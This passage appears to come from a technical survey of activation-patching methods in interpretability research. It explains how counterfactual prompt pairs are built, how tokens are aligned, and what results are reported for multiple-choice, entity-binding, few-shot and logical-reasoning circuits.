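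They patched clean states into the counterfactual run at the line break after each option, where a model can summarise what it has just read. The clean state from "(A) white" could reasonably go at the line break after the counterfactual prompt's "white" option, which matches by content, or after its option (A), which matches by letter. They moved the state of the option involved in the swap in the same way.

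They also compared patching the whole residual stream with patching only a single direction in it. They found this direction by training a linear classifier to predict from the residual stream whether the option was the right one. The scores measure how far each patch restored the logit of the clean answer, A.

| Edit | Clean state from "(A) white" goes after | What differs between the two states | Llama, one direction | Llama, whole state | Qwen, one direction | Qwen, whole state |
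|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap letters | (C) white | Letter | −0.01 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Swap letters | (A) black | Text, position, correctness | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Swap texts | (C) white | Letter, position | −0.28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Swap texts | (A) black | Text, correctness | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.91 |

The single direction works only when Wong and colleagues match the states by letter, which they take as a sign that the direction has some connection to the letter. A simpler explanation, that the direction only marks an option as right or wrong, also fits the results, apart from the negative score of −0.28. Under this explanation, matching by content replaces "right" with "right", so the patch should do nothing. Matching by letter marks "(A) black" as right and "(C) white" as wrong, so the model should answer A.

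The whole-state patch in the top row is better evidence about letters. The two states follow the same text in the same place, and both options are right, so the states differ mainly in the letter. Patching restored the clean answer completely in Llama and by about three quarters in Qwen. The state after an option therefore seems to include the option's letter, and the model uses that information.

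The bottom row is harder to explain. In Llama, replacing the whole state restored much less than changing one direction did, but in Qwen it restored much more. Wong and colleagues suggest that in Llama, a whole state taken from a different text clashes with its surroundings.

They also trained classifiers to predict which of the four options the model would choose, then shuffled the letters without retraining the classifiers. In the middle layers, just after the last option, the classifiers still identified the chosen option's position in the list but not its new letter. In late layers, close to the answer, the reverse was true. Wong and colleagues conclude that the models first choose an option and attach the letter later.

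A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use, so they patched the directions these classifiers relied on. Patching just after the last option had almost no effect, and the effect rose sharply only at the opening bracket where the answer begins. When the letters are swapped, the winning option is in the same place in both prompts, so the near-zero effect after the last option is uninformative. When the texts are swapped, the winning option changes place, so the near-zero effect is evidence against the idea that the position stored at that one token controls the answer. The model may instead use the option summaries at earlier tokens.

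### The benchmark's fixed pairs

Mueller and colleagues fixed the counterfactual for every prompt in their benchmark, MIB, so that researchers can compare methods on the same test. For multiple choice, their algorithm has one variable for the correct option's position and another for the answer letter, but it doesn't model how the position is determined. Their three kinds of counterfactual change the position, the letters or both.

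When both the position and the letter change, patching a component that holds the position should make the model give the clean prompt's letter at the counterfactual position, while patching one that holds the letter should make it give the counterfactual prompt's letter. None of the three edits targets the content, so a component that carried only the colour could appear to have no effect.

The benchmark provides 260 simple questions about colours and several thousand school science questions. It scores only pairs for which the model answers both prompts correctly. Contestants submit a location in the model and a method for selecting part of the activation there. Their score is the interchange intervention accuracy on pairs they haven't seen. A separate contest scores whole circuits by how well they preserve the model's logit difference at many circuit sizes.

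The strongest of the original methods is distributed alignment search, or DAS. It uses training pairs to learn a few directions in the residual stream such that swapping only those directions gives the predicted answers. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these accuracies for the colour questions, taking the best layer each time:

| Model | Letter, whole state | Letter, DAS | Position, whole state | Position, DAS |
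|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 97% | 77% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 68% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

The perfect letter scores for the whole state are expected, because a late enough patch at the final token transfers the finished answer. For position, patching the whole state scored only 77% in Gemma and 68% in Llama, while patching just a few directions raised both scores above 90%. The position and the letter apparently sit in the same vector at the same layer, and DAS can change one without changing the other.

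If the three kinds of pair count equally, a patch can score 33% for position without carrying any information about it. A patch that does nothing gives the answer that position predicts whenever only the letters change. A patch that carries only the letter does so whenever only the position changes, because the two variables then predict the same answer. Averaged over all layers, patching the whole state scored between 44% and 49%, not far above this baseline.

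One team in the 2025 shared task extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised the average position score in Llama from 77% to 81%. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. Such a method can learn to compute the position itself and then steer the model to the predicted answer. Well-chosen pairs don't prevent this, so a good score from a very flexible method is weaker evidence than the same score from a simple one.

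### Attributes that should stay the same

The pairs that change only the letters check that patching a component for position doesn't change the answer when it shouldn't. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around such checks. Suppose a researcher thinks that a few directions in the state at "Paris" encode the continent. Copying the values along those directions from "Tokyo is a large city" into "Paris is in the continent of" should change "Europe" to "Asia", but copying them into "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Tokyo sentence doesn't prompt the model for a continent or a language, so the patch can't carry over an answer the model has already prepared.

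The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the target attribute and one for preserving the others. Replacing the whole state at the city's name should in theory score 50%, since it would change every attribute. In Llama2-7B, this replacement scored 40.5% across cities, people and three other types of entity. The best method, a version of DAS also trained to preserve the other attributes, scored 60.1% on entities held out of training.

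None of the five methods that learned from labelled examples could cleanly separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. These attributes may be linked, as subject and attractor are in the agreement task, but here the link may lie inside the model. If the model derives a city's language from its country, changing the country should also change the language, and the benchmark would count this correct behaviour as a failure.

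### Remembering who has what

A text such as "Ann has the cup, Bob has the key" poses a similar problem. To answer "What does Bob have?", a model has to connect Bob to the key. It could do this by position, retrieving the second object because Bob is the second person, or by matching the name "Bob".

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies this with short stories about two people who can't see each other's actions. In the clean story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The counterfactual story reverses the order of the people and containers and uses new drinks, so Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle. The question stays the same, but its answer changes from coffee to tea.

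They patched the residual stream at the final token, the colon after "Answer". Each theory about what it holds predicts a different drink:

- If it holds the answer itself, the model should say "tea".
- If it holds the order, here "first", the model should fetch the first drink in the clean story and say "beer".
- If it holds only the name "Carla" or the word "cup", the question is the same in both prompts and the model should still say "coffee".

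In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, patching any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories. Patching beyond layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 test pairs. The final token therefore first holds a pointer to a place in the story, and the model retrieves the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

To find what the pointer points to, Prakash and colleagues reversed the two sentences without changing any words. The right answer is "coffee" in both versions. They copied the states at "beer" and "coffee" from the reversed story to the same words in the clean one. If those states held only the drinks' names, the answer would not change. If they also held each drink's place in the order, the patch would swap the order labels and the model would output "beer". The results matched this second prediction best when they patched layers 33 to 38.

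A similar patch at the people and containers seems to fail at first. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to the model copying the order of these words both to the drinks, as an address, and to the question, as a pointer. Patching the people and containers changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. When the researchers kept the states at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, and the answer switched to the other drink for patches in layers 20 to 34.

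This can also leave a gap in an ordinary sweep. In stories that state whether one person can see the other, changing that sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to a drink. Patching the sentence produced the same change in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Between those ranges, patching worked only when both were patched together. A researcher who patched one site at a time might conclude that the information had disappeared for several layers.

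### Longer lists

With only two people, every item is either first or last. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and designed pairs that separate three ways of finding an item. This is their shortest illustration:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
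| Counterfactual | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They again patched the state at the final token, this time from the counterfactual run into the clean run.

- Under the positional mechanism, the state holds the place of the person in the question. Ann is second in the counterfactual prompt, so the model should answer "jam".
- Under the lexical mechanism, it holds the name "Ann". Ann loves ale in the clean prompt, so the model should answer "ale".
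- Under what they call the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer word, "pie". That word also occurs in the clean prompt, so the model should answer "pie".

If the patch has no effect, the model should still answer "tea".

"Pie" is also the counterfactual prompt's own answer, so this pair can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced Ann's "pie" with "cod", which appears nowhere in the clean prompt. A finished answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer would have no match in the clean prompt. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer just before retrieval, but it did one layer later, which rules out the explanation that it never names absent items.

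Position alone controlled the answer only near the ends of a long list. In the middle of a list of 20, it accounted for about 20% of Gemma-2 2B's answers. Many of the remaining answers followed the name or the pointer. Others named an item close to the predicted position, so the model may have represented position only approximately. The pattern was similar in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and in two of those models on all ten tasks.

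Which mechanism was stronger also depended on the question. For "Who loves tea?", the answer, "Tim", comes before "tea" in the context. Because of the causal mask, the state at "Tim" can't contain "tea", so the model can't find "Tim" by searching for "tea". The reflexive mechanism was stronger for questions like this, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when the answer came last in its group.

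These results help interpret the story about Bob and Carla, whose two positions are at the ends of the list, where position is most reliable. Because the drinks are new, a reflexive pointer has no target, so that prompt pair could not have revealed one. A name search would have produced "coffee", so the consistent "beer" is good evidence against a name search in stories of that length.

To measure how the three mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula for the score of the item in group $i$:

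$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. The positional mechanism contributes a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two contribute sharp peaks at $i_L$ and $i_R$. For each of the 8,000 combinations of these three indices, 150 patches were run, and the formula was compared with the model's actual probabilities using a similarity measure from 0 to 1.

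The full formula scored 0.95 in Gemma-2 2B. A theory that put all the probability on the group at $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every group as equally likely. This comparison somewhat understates the role of position, because the theory allowed no uncertainty about the place. The bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. About half the improvement therefore comes from letting position be approximate, though the name and the pointer still add a good deal.

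A drawback of these pairs is that they force the mechanisms to disagree, whereas in an ordinary prompt the position, the name and the pointer all lead to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs in which position agreed with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the shared answer. The 20% for position in the middle of a list therefore measures how often the model follows position when the mechanisms conflict, and position may contribute more when they agree.

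## Few-shot reasoning: corrupting the facts, the rules or the demonstrations

A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples, called demonstrations, followed by an unsolved problem. The model has to infer from the demonstrations how to solve it. This gives the researcher more to corrupt than a single question does. The researcher can corrupt the demonstrations, or change the final problem so that one step of the model's written reasoning comes out differently.

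### Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an older and simpler corruption. A clean prompt might be "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the correct answer is "dirty". The corrupted prompt pairs the example inputs with the wrong outputs, as in "hot → small, big → cold, clean →".

Todd and colleagues patched one attention head at a time, at the last token. They patched in the head's average output over many clean prompts for the same task, rather than its output on one matching clean prompt. An average over many different words can't carry information specific to "dirty", so a head that makes "dirty" more likely is probably supplying information about the task. They took the ten heads in GPT-J with the largest effects and summed their average outputs to get what they call a function vector. Adding this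 vector to GPT-J's activations on prompts without demonstrations raised its accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

Shuffling the answers removes the relation between inputs and outputs but leaves other useful information in the prompt. Todd and colleagues tested only words that the model got right with ten clean demonstrations, so clean accuracy is 100% by construction. GPT-J scored 39.1% with shuffled answers and 5.5% with no demonstrations, so the shuffled demonstrations kept just over a third of the gain from clean ones (33.6 of 94.5 points).

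Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, point out that demonstrations with random labels still show the kind of input, the set of possible outputs and the format. On 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, random labels lowered the performance of nearly all of their 12 models by no more than 5 points. Because shuffling the labels does so little damage on tasks like these, a patch has almost nothing to restore, and the corruption is better suited to open-ended tasks such as antonyms.

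Other edits remove different parts of the demonstrations. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) identified one group of heads that recognises the possible labels and another that chooses between them. When they scrambled the letters of the example texts, removing the choosing heads barely mattered, since there was no longer a relation between text and label to learn. When they replaced "negative" and "positive" with "0" and "1", removing the recognising heads had little effect.

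A function vector can contain more than the relation, even though shuffling keeps the same set of outputs. The vector is the sum of the heads' whole outputs, not of the differences between their clean and shuffled outputs, so it can include information that both prompts share. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found such information in function vectors, using corrupted prompts that keep the outputs and replace the inputs with unrelated words, as in "house → cold, eagle → small". Function vectors for the same concept pointed in almost unrelated directions when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. In one test on Llama 3.1 70B, an antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points. Patching from one format into the other still identified the same heads, so these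 heads do drive the answer, but their outputs encode the format as well as the task.

### A reasoning chain with visible decisions

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, use prompts in which the model writes out a proof. Single letters stand for statements, and the demonstrations show complete proofs in a fixed notation. This is one of their problems with most of its facts and rules left out:

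```
Rule2: If O then U
Rule5: If M then N
Rule14: O is true
Rule15: M is true
Question: truth value of N?

KB = {O, M}
=> F(KB['O'], Rule2) => 'U'
KB = {O, M, U}
=> F(KB['M'], Rule5) => 'N'
```

"KB" lists the facts known so far, and each line starting with an arrow applies a rule to one or two of them. The step from O to U doesn't help prove N, but it appears because the chain follows a fixed search order in which O comes first.

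Most tokens in such a chain are easy to predict. Nguyen and colleagues looked for tokens of the correct chain to which the model gave a probability below 0.8, and found that most came from three decisions: which fact to use, whether to add another fact, and which rule to apply. These decisions are hard for the models. Qwen3-8B got about 65% of steps right and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 50%.

### Four edits

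For each decision, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts with different correct tokens at that point in the chain. They included the chain up to the decision in each prompt, so the model only had to predict the next token. They then patched heads at two places, the edited text and the token just before the decision, and named the heads they found by location.

| Edit | Decision it alters | Heads sought at the edited text | Heads sought just before the decision |
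|---|---|---|---|
| Change a used fact | Which fact to use | Read the facts | Choose a fact |
| Rewrite two rules | Whether to add another fact | Read the rules' conditions | Match conditions with known facts |
| Change the condition of a used rule | Which rule to apply | Read the rule | Choose the rule |
| Change the search order in the demonstrations | Which fact to use | Read the search order | Follow the search order |

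In the fact-edit example, "Q is true" becomes "K is true", and K also replaces Q in the chain's list of known facts. The clean chain uses Q next, and the corrupted chain uses K. Both letters are third in the list, so the sweep misses a head that carries only the position of the fact to use. The multiple-choice pairs that kept the right option in the same position have the same problem.

The edit to two rules changes where the model should stop selecting facts. The clean prompt contains "If V then N", so the model writes V and then the rule. In the corrupted prompt, a previously unused rule becomes "If V, B then N" and the old rule no longer leads from V to N, so the model must also write B before the rule. In the printed example, the old rule becomes "If V then K", so stopping after V would still allow a valid step, though not one that reaches N. The written procedure rules out that step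 by changing the old rule's condition instead of its conclusion.

In the problem above, the rule edit changes "If O then U" to "If P then U", and nothing in the prompt establishes P. O is now useless on its own, so the corrupted chain begins with M and rule 5 instead of O and rule 2.

The last edit leaves the final problem unchanged. In the example, the clean demonstrations use depth-first search, continuing each step from the newest fact. The corrupted ones use breadth-first search, taking facts in the order they became known. The final problem starts with six facts, including I, and the model has just derived O. It should use O next after the clean demonstrations and I after the corrupted ones. Either choice gives a valid deduction, so only the demonstrations determine which is right, which makes this the cleanest of the four pairs.

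It is also a better-formed alternative to shuffled answers, because the corrupted demonstrations follow a consistent rule of their own. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) does something similar with three-item patterns, pairing ABA demonstrations with ABB ones. Patching at the last item of each demonstration isolated one kind of head, and patching at the final token isolated another. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses the same contrast and finds heads of the first kind in its model's first layer, where they attend from the third item to whichever earlier item it repeats.

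### Matching the chains and choosing where to patch

Nguyen and colleagues' program generates a problem, applies the edit and keeps the pair only if the two prompts have the same structure. It makes up to ten attempts for every pair required. For the search-order edit, each demonstration's corrupted chain must also be as long as the clean one. Equal length allows activations to be patched position by position and keeps the decision at the same stage of the proof. If one chain were a step shorter, a patching sweep could pick up heads that track how much of the proof is left.

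The published algorithm checks the structure but not whether the model makes the right choice on either prompt. Qwen3-8B and Llama get between a third and a half of all steps wrong, so for some pairs there is probably little correct behaviour for patching to restore.

Nguyen and colleagues measure each head's effect as the rise in the clean token's probability. In the rule edit, a patch at the text of rule 2 tests whether the head helps to represent that rule; other heads must still carry the information to the decision. A patch just before the rule number tests what the head contributes to the choice of rule, using information that could come from the rules, the facts, the chain or the demonstrations.

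In all four models tested, which also included Qwen3-4B and Phi-4, the reading heads were in earlier layers than the deciding heads. The experimental design makes this order likely anyway, because a head's output at the text of a rule can affect the decision only through later layers.

Rule selection depended on very few heads. In Llama, a single head raised the probability of the clean rule by more than 30 percentage points, and the largest effects in the Qwen models were above 12 points. Nguyen and colleagues also describe an order across the layers, in which the model first matches conditions, then applies the search order, and then chooses the fact and the rule. The individual heads in Llama fit this order less neatly. Information about matching conditions came together in layer 19, about choosing a rule in layers 17 and 28, and about choosing a fact in layers 18 and 30. We also can't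 infer the order of the decisions from the order of the layers, because the model makes these decisions at different tokens and has already written the fact when it chooses the rule.

Some heads appeared in the results for several edits. In Llama, heads 10.1, 10.2 and 11.12 were among the top five for reading facts, rules and rule conditions, and head 17.24 took part in several decisions. In the Qwen models, the heads that recurred across edits were mainly deciding heads. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that such heads perform several reasoning tasks. The reading heads may have a simpler explanation. All three edits replace letters in the problem, so a head that only represents which letter is at a given place would respond to each edit.

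### Removing the heads

To test whether the models need these heads, Nguyen and colleagues set their outputs to zero at every token. They removed the top five heads for each role, or eight in Phi-4. The reading and deciding heads for one decision made up about 1% of a model's heads. On the artificial problems, removing any of these groups did more damage than removing a random 3% of heads. Removing the groups for all three decisions reduced the share of correct steps to nearly zero in every model. (The heads from the search-order edit were not part of this test.)

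The damage extended to two established logic benchmarks. Phi-4 fell to 44.6% on ProntoQA, which has two possible answers, and to 29.2% on ProofWriter, which has three, so it did no better than guessing. It still wrote its chains in the right format. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, removing one group of heads did about as much harm as removing random heads, but removing all three groups did substantially more, so the heads are evidently not used only for deduction.

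These results show that the heads matter, but they are weaker evidence for the role assigned to each one. If the rule-choosing heads do choose the rules, a model without them should mostly select the right facts and then the wrong rules. Accuracy over whole steps doesn't distinguish this error from others.

### When one edit changes two decisions

Editing a rule can change much of a proof, because if the model can no longer derive U, every later step that needs U changes too. These later changes don't distort the patching result, since they come after the one token scored, but any changes the edit causes before that token do affect it.

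The rule edit changes the fact that the model writes just before choosing a rule, from O in the clean chain to M in the corrupted chain. A head that looks up a rule for that fact will therefore differ between the runs, and so will a head that only repeats the fact. The sweep can't distinguish either from a head that responds to the edited condition. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that rule selection relies on so few heads because choosing the fact first makes the choice of rule more predictable. That seems plausible, but it also means that the large effect in Llama may partly measure the difference between O and M.

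The same change can hide heads that read the rule. Even if a patch fully restores "If O then U" in the corrupted run, the chain there has already selected M, so rule 5 is still the right choice and the restored rule does not apply. The S-inhibition heads went undetected for a similar reason when the original names were missing from the prompt.

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by starting with a broad edit and then narrowing it. One of its problems has the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E" and asks for the value of C. Changing only the question, from C to E, changes the relevant rule, the relevant facts and the first letter of the proof, so this edit finds heads for every step at once. In Gemma-2-9B, one of them is head 19.11, which puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the relevant rule.

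To test whether such a head locates the rule, they use a second counterfactual that only swaps the positions of the two rules. They patch the head's keys, the vectors at earlier tokens that its query is compared with. If the head locates the rule, this patch should redirect its attention. Changing the question can't provide this test, because the activations before the question are identical in both runs. For the same reason, it can't show whether the model processes the rules before it reads the question. Hong and colleagues describe their models as mostly waiting for the question, but supporting that claim requires edits to the rules or facts.

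A swap of this kind would also fix the rule edit. Rule 2 could become "If M then N" and rule 5 "If O then U". The chain would still select O and derive U, and only the rule number would change, from 2 to 5. Restoring the clean text of both rules should then bring back the answer 2, because O is still present and rule 2 applies to it again. A companion pair could keep all the facts and rules the same and change only the fact already written in the chain, from O to M. A head that responds to the companion pair but not to the swap probably just carries the chosen fact, while a head that looks up the matching rule should respond to both.

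## Pairs whose tokens do not line up

Most of the edits to the logic puzzles replace one letter with another, so every later token keeps its position. When the edit replaces an ordinary word, the new word may have an extra token even if it looks just like the original to a reader, and every later word then moves one position along. The pair loses its token alignment, the property that each position plays the same role in both prompts.

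### One extra token

Suppose the clean prompt is "The Space Needle is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in", and each word is one token.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | The | Space | Needle | is | in | |
| Corrupted | The | Golden | Gate | Bridge | is | in |

If a program matches positions by number, restoring the clean state at position 4 overwrites "Bridge" with the state of "is". Patching position 3 puts the state of "Needle", the last token of the clean subject, into the middle of the corrupted subject. Position 6 has no clean counterpart.

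Patching after the last layer shows how misleading this can be. With aligned prompts, patching the final position there always gives an effect of 1. In this pair, the patch copies the clean state at "in", which would produce "Seattle", onto "is" at position 5. The model's answer still comes from position 6, so the effect is 0.

A researcher can avoid these mismatches by matching words instead of position numbers, so that "is" goes to "is" and "in" to "in". But the copied states still come from a different position in the sentence. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token embeddings, so the clean state at "is" brings traces of position 4 into position 5. A head that attends to the previous token may then attend to the wrong one. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models instead use position information when a head compares two tokens. This reduces the problem, although their states can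 still contain information about distance that earlier layers computed.

The change in length can alter a variable the model uses. In GPT-2 small, the duplicate-token and induction heads seem to signal how far back the repeated name first occurred. If a corrupted prompt replaced "store" with "train station" between the two mentions of John, that distance would grow by one token, and these heads could show an effect even though both names stayed the same.

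Averaging effects by position across a dataset can be misleading even if the two prompts in every pair align perfectly. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.6 at the last subject token and none elsewhere. The subject ends at position 3 in half the pairs and at position 4 in the other half. The average effect is then 0.3 at each position, so the head appears to have a weak effect at both.

### Estimates that subtract position by position

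Misalignment is a bigger problem for methods that estimate patching effects from gradients. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, count 32,491 connections between components in GPT-2 small and about a million in the larger models they study. Patching each one separately takes a run per connection. Attribution patching instead estimates all the effects from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation. For a connection that carries $z_t$ at position $t$ in the first run and $z'_t$ in the second, the estimate is

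$$\text{effect} \approx \sum_t (z'_t - z_t)^\top \frac{\partial M}{\partial z_t}$$

Here $M$ is the metric, usually the logit difference, and the gradient measures how strongly $M$ responds to a small change in $z_t$.

The formula matches states by position number. If one prompt has five tokens and the other has six, the sixth token's state has no counterpart to subtract. If the prompts are the same length but tokens at the same position play different roles, the calculation runs without an error but compares unrelated words. Because the sum covers every position, one extra token early in a prompt distorts all the later terms.

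### Choosing words that fit

The simplest remedy is to allow only single-token words, as Wang and colleagues did for names. Rai and colleagues likewise give every corrupted prompt the same token length as its clean prompt, for example by changing "10 + 50 =" to "27 + 13 =".

The drawback is that the choice of words depends on the tokenizer. Rai and colleagues ran their addition experiments only on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.6% on sums like "10 + 50 =", but the expected answer for that model was only a fragment of a number, so the score is a poor measure of its ability to add.

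A researcher therefore has to recheck a word list for each tokenizer, as with the two-digit years. To compare several models on identical prompts, a researcher can keep only the words that are single tokens for every model, which shortens the list further. A separate list for each model keeps more words, but the models' results may then differ because the words differ.

The filter also favours certain names. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often occur together in a sample of text, so a name gets its own token only if it is common in that sample. If the sample is mostly English, common English first names are more likely to pass the filter than rare ones and many names from other languages. Sample prompts in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* contain Michael, Jennifer, Kimberly and Crystal. Its gender-bias task uses 32 single-token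 professions, which can include "nurse" and "mechanic" but not "flight attendant".

In factual prompts, subjects that are countries or large cities are more likely to pass than small towns, products or people's full names. These subjects probably also appear most often in the model's training data, so a circuit found with them may not describe how the model recalls an obscure fact. Neither paper measures how much this matters.

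### Dropping pairs, padding them or patching fewer positions

A researcher can allow longer names and drop only the pairs whose prompts differ in length, as Zhang and Nanda did for PairedFacts. The researcher can then use a subject only if the data contain another subject with the same number of tokens and a different answer, so unusually long names are hard to keep.

Two prompts of equal length can also have tokens with different roles at the same position. If each word is one token, "The Space Needle is in" and "The Kremlin is located in" both have five tokens, but position 3 holds "Needle" in the first and "is" in the second. A filter that only counts tokens would accept this pair.

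Padding keeps more pairs by adding tokens to the shorter prompt, but the result depends on where those tokens are placed. Putting one filler token at the start of "The Space Needle is in" lines up "Needle" with "Bridge" in the Golden Gate Bridge prompt, and all the later tokens line up too. Putting it after "Needle" lines up "Needle" with "Gate" and the filler with "Bridge".

The filler also adds a difference between the prompts, so components that react to an odd token can show effects. An ordinary word can work better. "The famous Space Needle is in" has six tokens and lines up with the Golden Gate Bridge prompt throughout, though "famous" slightly changes the content.

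The researcher can also patch only positions with a clear role, such as the last subject token and the final token. This works for subjects of any length, but it can't find information at other positions. In "Windows Media Player", it would have missed the first token, which was the decisive one. Wang and colleagues' labels for the indirect-object task are a broader version of this approach, with five single-token roles that every template shares.

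Alignment also matters when a later step refers to individual tokens. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to predict the effect of a patch at a given token and layer. One of their pairs is "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", where each token has an obvious counterpart. If one city name had more tokens than the other, a question about patching the third token would no longer have a clear meaning.

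### Automatic checks in CircuitKIT

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library, CircuitKIT, that handles alignment while it prepares a dataset. The user supplies a table of data and writes templates for the clean and corrupted prompts. The program fills the templates row by row, splits the text into tokens and applies one of three options:

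- `filter` drops misaligned pairs. It is the default when a tokenizer is available.
- `pad_question` adds neutral tokens to the question part of the corrupted prompt, up to a boundary marker. This helps only if the corrupted prompt is the shorter one.
- `none` leaves the pairs as they are.

For datasets from Hugging Face, the library also runs checks before it spends compute on finding a circuit. It compares the token counts of the two prompts and checks that each answer is a single token. It tests whether the model answers correctly often enough and shows a usable logit difference, and it looks for repeated pairs and unbalanced classes. It then rates the data green, yellow (likely to give noisy results), or red (unsuitable). The accuracy check should catch a failure like Llama-3-8B's on the year prompts.

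Seth and colleagues tried the library on a custom dataset of 334 rows, each with a harmful and a benign request, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The harmful request was the clean prompt, with the answer "No", and the benign request was the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Yes". The filter kept 265 pairs and dropped 69, about a fifth.

Unrelated requests would seldom have the same length, so the high survival rate suggests that most rows pair requests with parallel wording, but it doesn't show that matching words occupy matching positions. Comparing the dropped rows with the rest would also be useful. If the dropped rows contained most of the rarer harmful terms, for example, the circuit would describe how the model refuses more familiar requests.

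The circuit found with the 265 pairs recovered 85% of the difference between the two kinds of request, but it included 256 of the model's 364 components. A different method, IBCircuit, could use all 334 rows because it learns from clean prompts alone which parts to keep. Keeping 70% of the neurons gave the right answer a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model.

Avoiding pairs in this way changes what the experiment tests, because without a corrupted prompt the circuit may also include neurons that handle what all the requests share, such as the yes/no format. The two circuits were also found using different methods and different units, so comparing them can't show what the 69 dropped pairs would have contributed.

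### Edits that change the answer and edits that keep it

If the user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can generate corrupted ones. Three of its edits are meant to change the answer. An entity swap replaces a named person or place with another of the same type, which usually keeps the token count the same. A token swap replaces a word with another of the same part of speech and checks that the new word is still one token. A role swap reorders a sentence so that the person acting and the person acted on change places.

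A role swap can misalign two prompts even when they have the same length. "The lawyer thanked the flight attendant" and "The flight attendant thanked the lawyer" each have six words, but "thanked" moves from third place to fourth.

Two other edits preserve the answer: paraphrasing the prompt and adding an irrelevant sentence as a distractor. Seth and colleagues intend these for testing a circuit after discovery, because attribution patching can't find a circuit with them. If the right answer to both prompts is "Paris", the logit difference subtracts the "Paris" logit from itself, so it is 0 on every run. Its gradient is therefore 0 too, and so is the estimated effect of every connection.

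Comparing "Paris" with a fixed wrong answer, such as "Rome", gives a non-zero gradient, but the logit difference is about the same in both runs, and the estimates mostly reflect the wording. The earlier answer-preserving pair of names was useful because it changed the subject's position, whereas a paraphrase isn't designed to change any such variable. During discovery, CircuitKIT warns the user or stops if the two prompts have the same answer.

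Seth and colleagues tested the refusal circuit with edited prompts, but the library rejected edits that changed the prompt's length. The role swap changed the circuit's score by 0.05, and the paraphrase changed it by 0.00. The paraphrase result is hard to interpret because Seth and colleagues warn that their automatic edits may leave safety-related prompts unchanged, and an unchanged prompt would also give a difference of exactly zero.

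### Spans instead of positions

Many automatic methods avoid aligning prompts across a dataset by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* describes two errors this causes. If a connection scores 5 at one position and −5 at another, the total is 0 and the method misses an important connection. A connection that scores 1 at each of 12 positions also outranks one that scores 10 at a single position.

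The paper measured both errors on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Preventing positive and negative scores from cancelling changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, while drawing a different sample of prompts changed 3.9%. Taking each connection's largest score instead of its total over positions changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample.

The paper's solution is to replace raw positions with spans, which are groups of neighbouring tokens that play the same role in every prompt. It works as follows:

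1. A person or a language model writes a schema, an ordered list of spans that covers the whole prompt. In a set of prompts about the length of events, a "subject" span could hold "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another.
2. Each token in each prompt goes into exactly one span.
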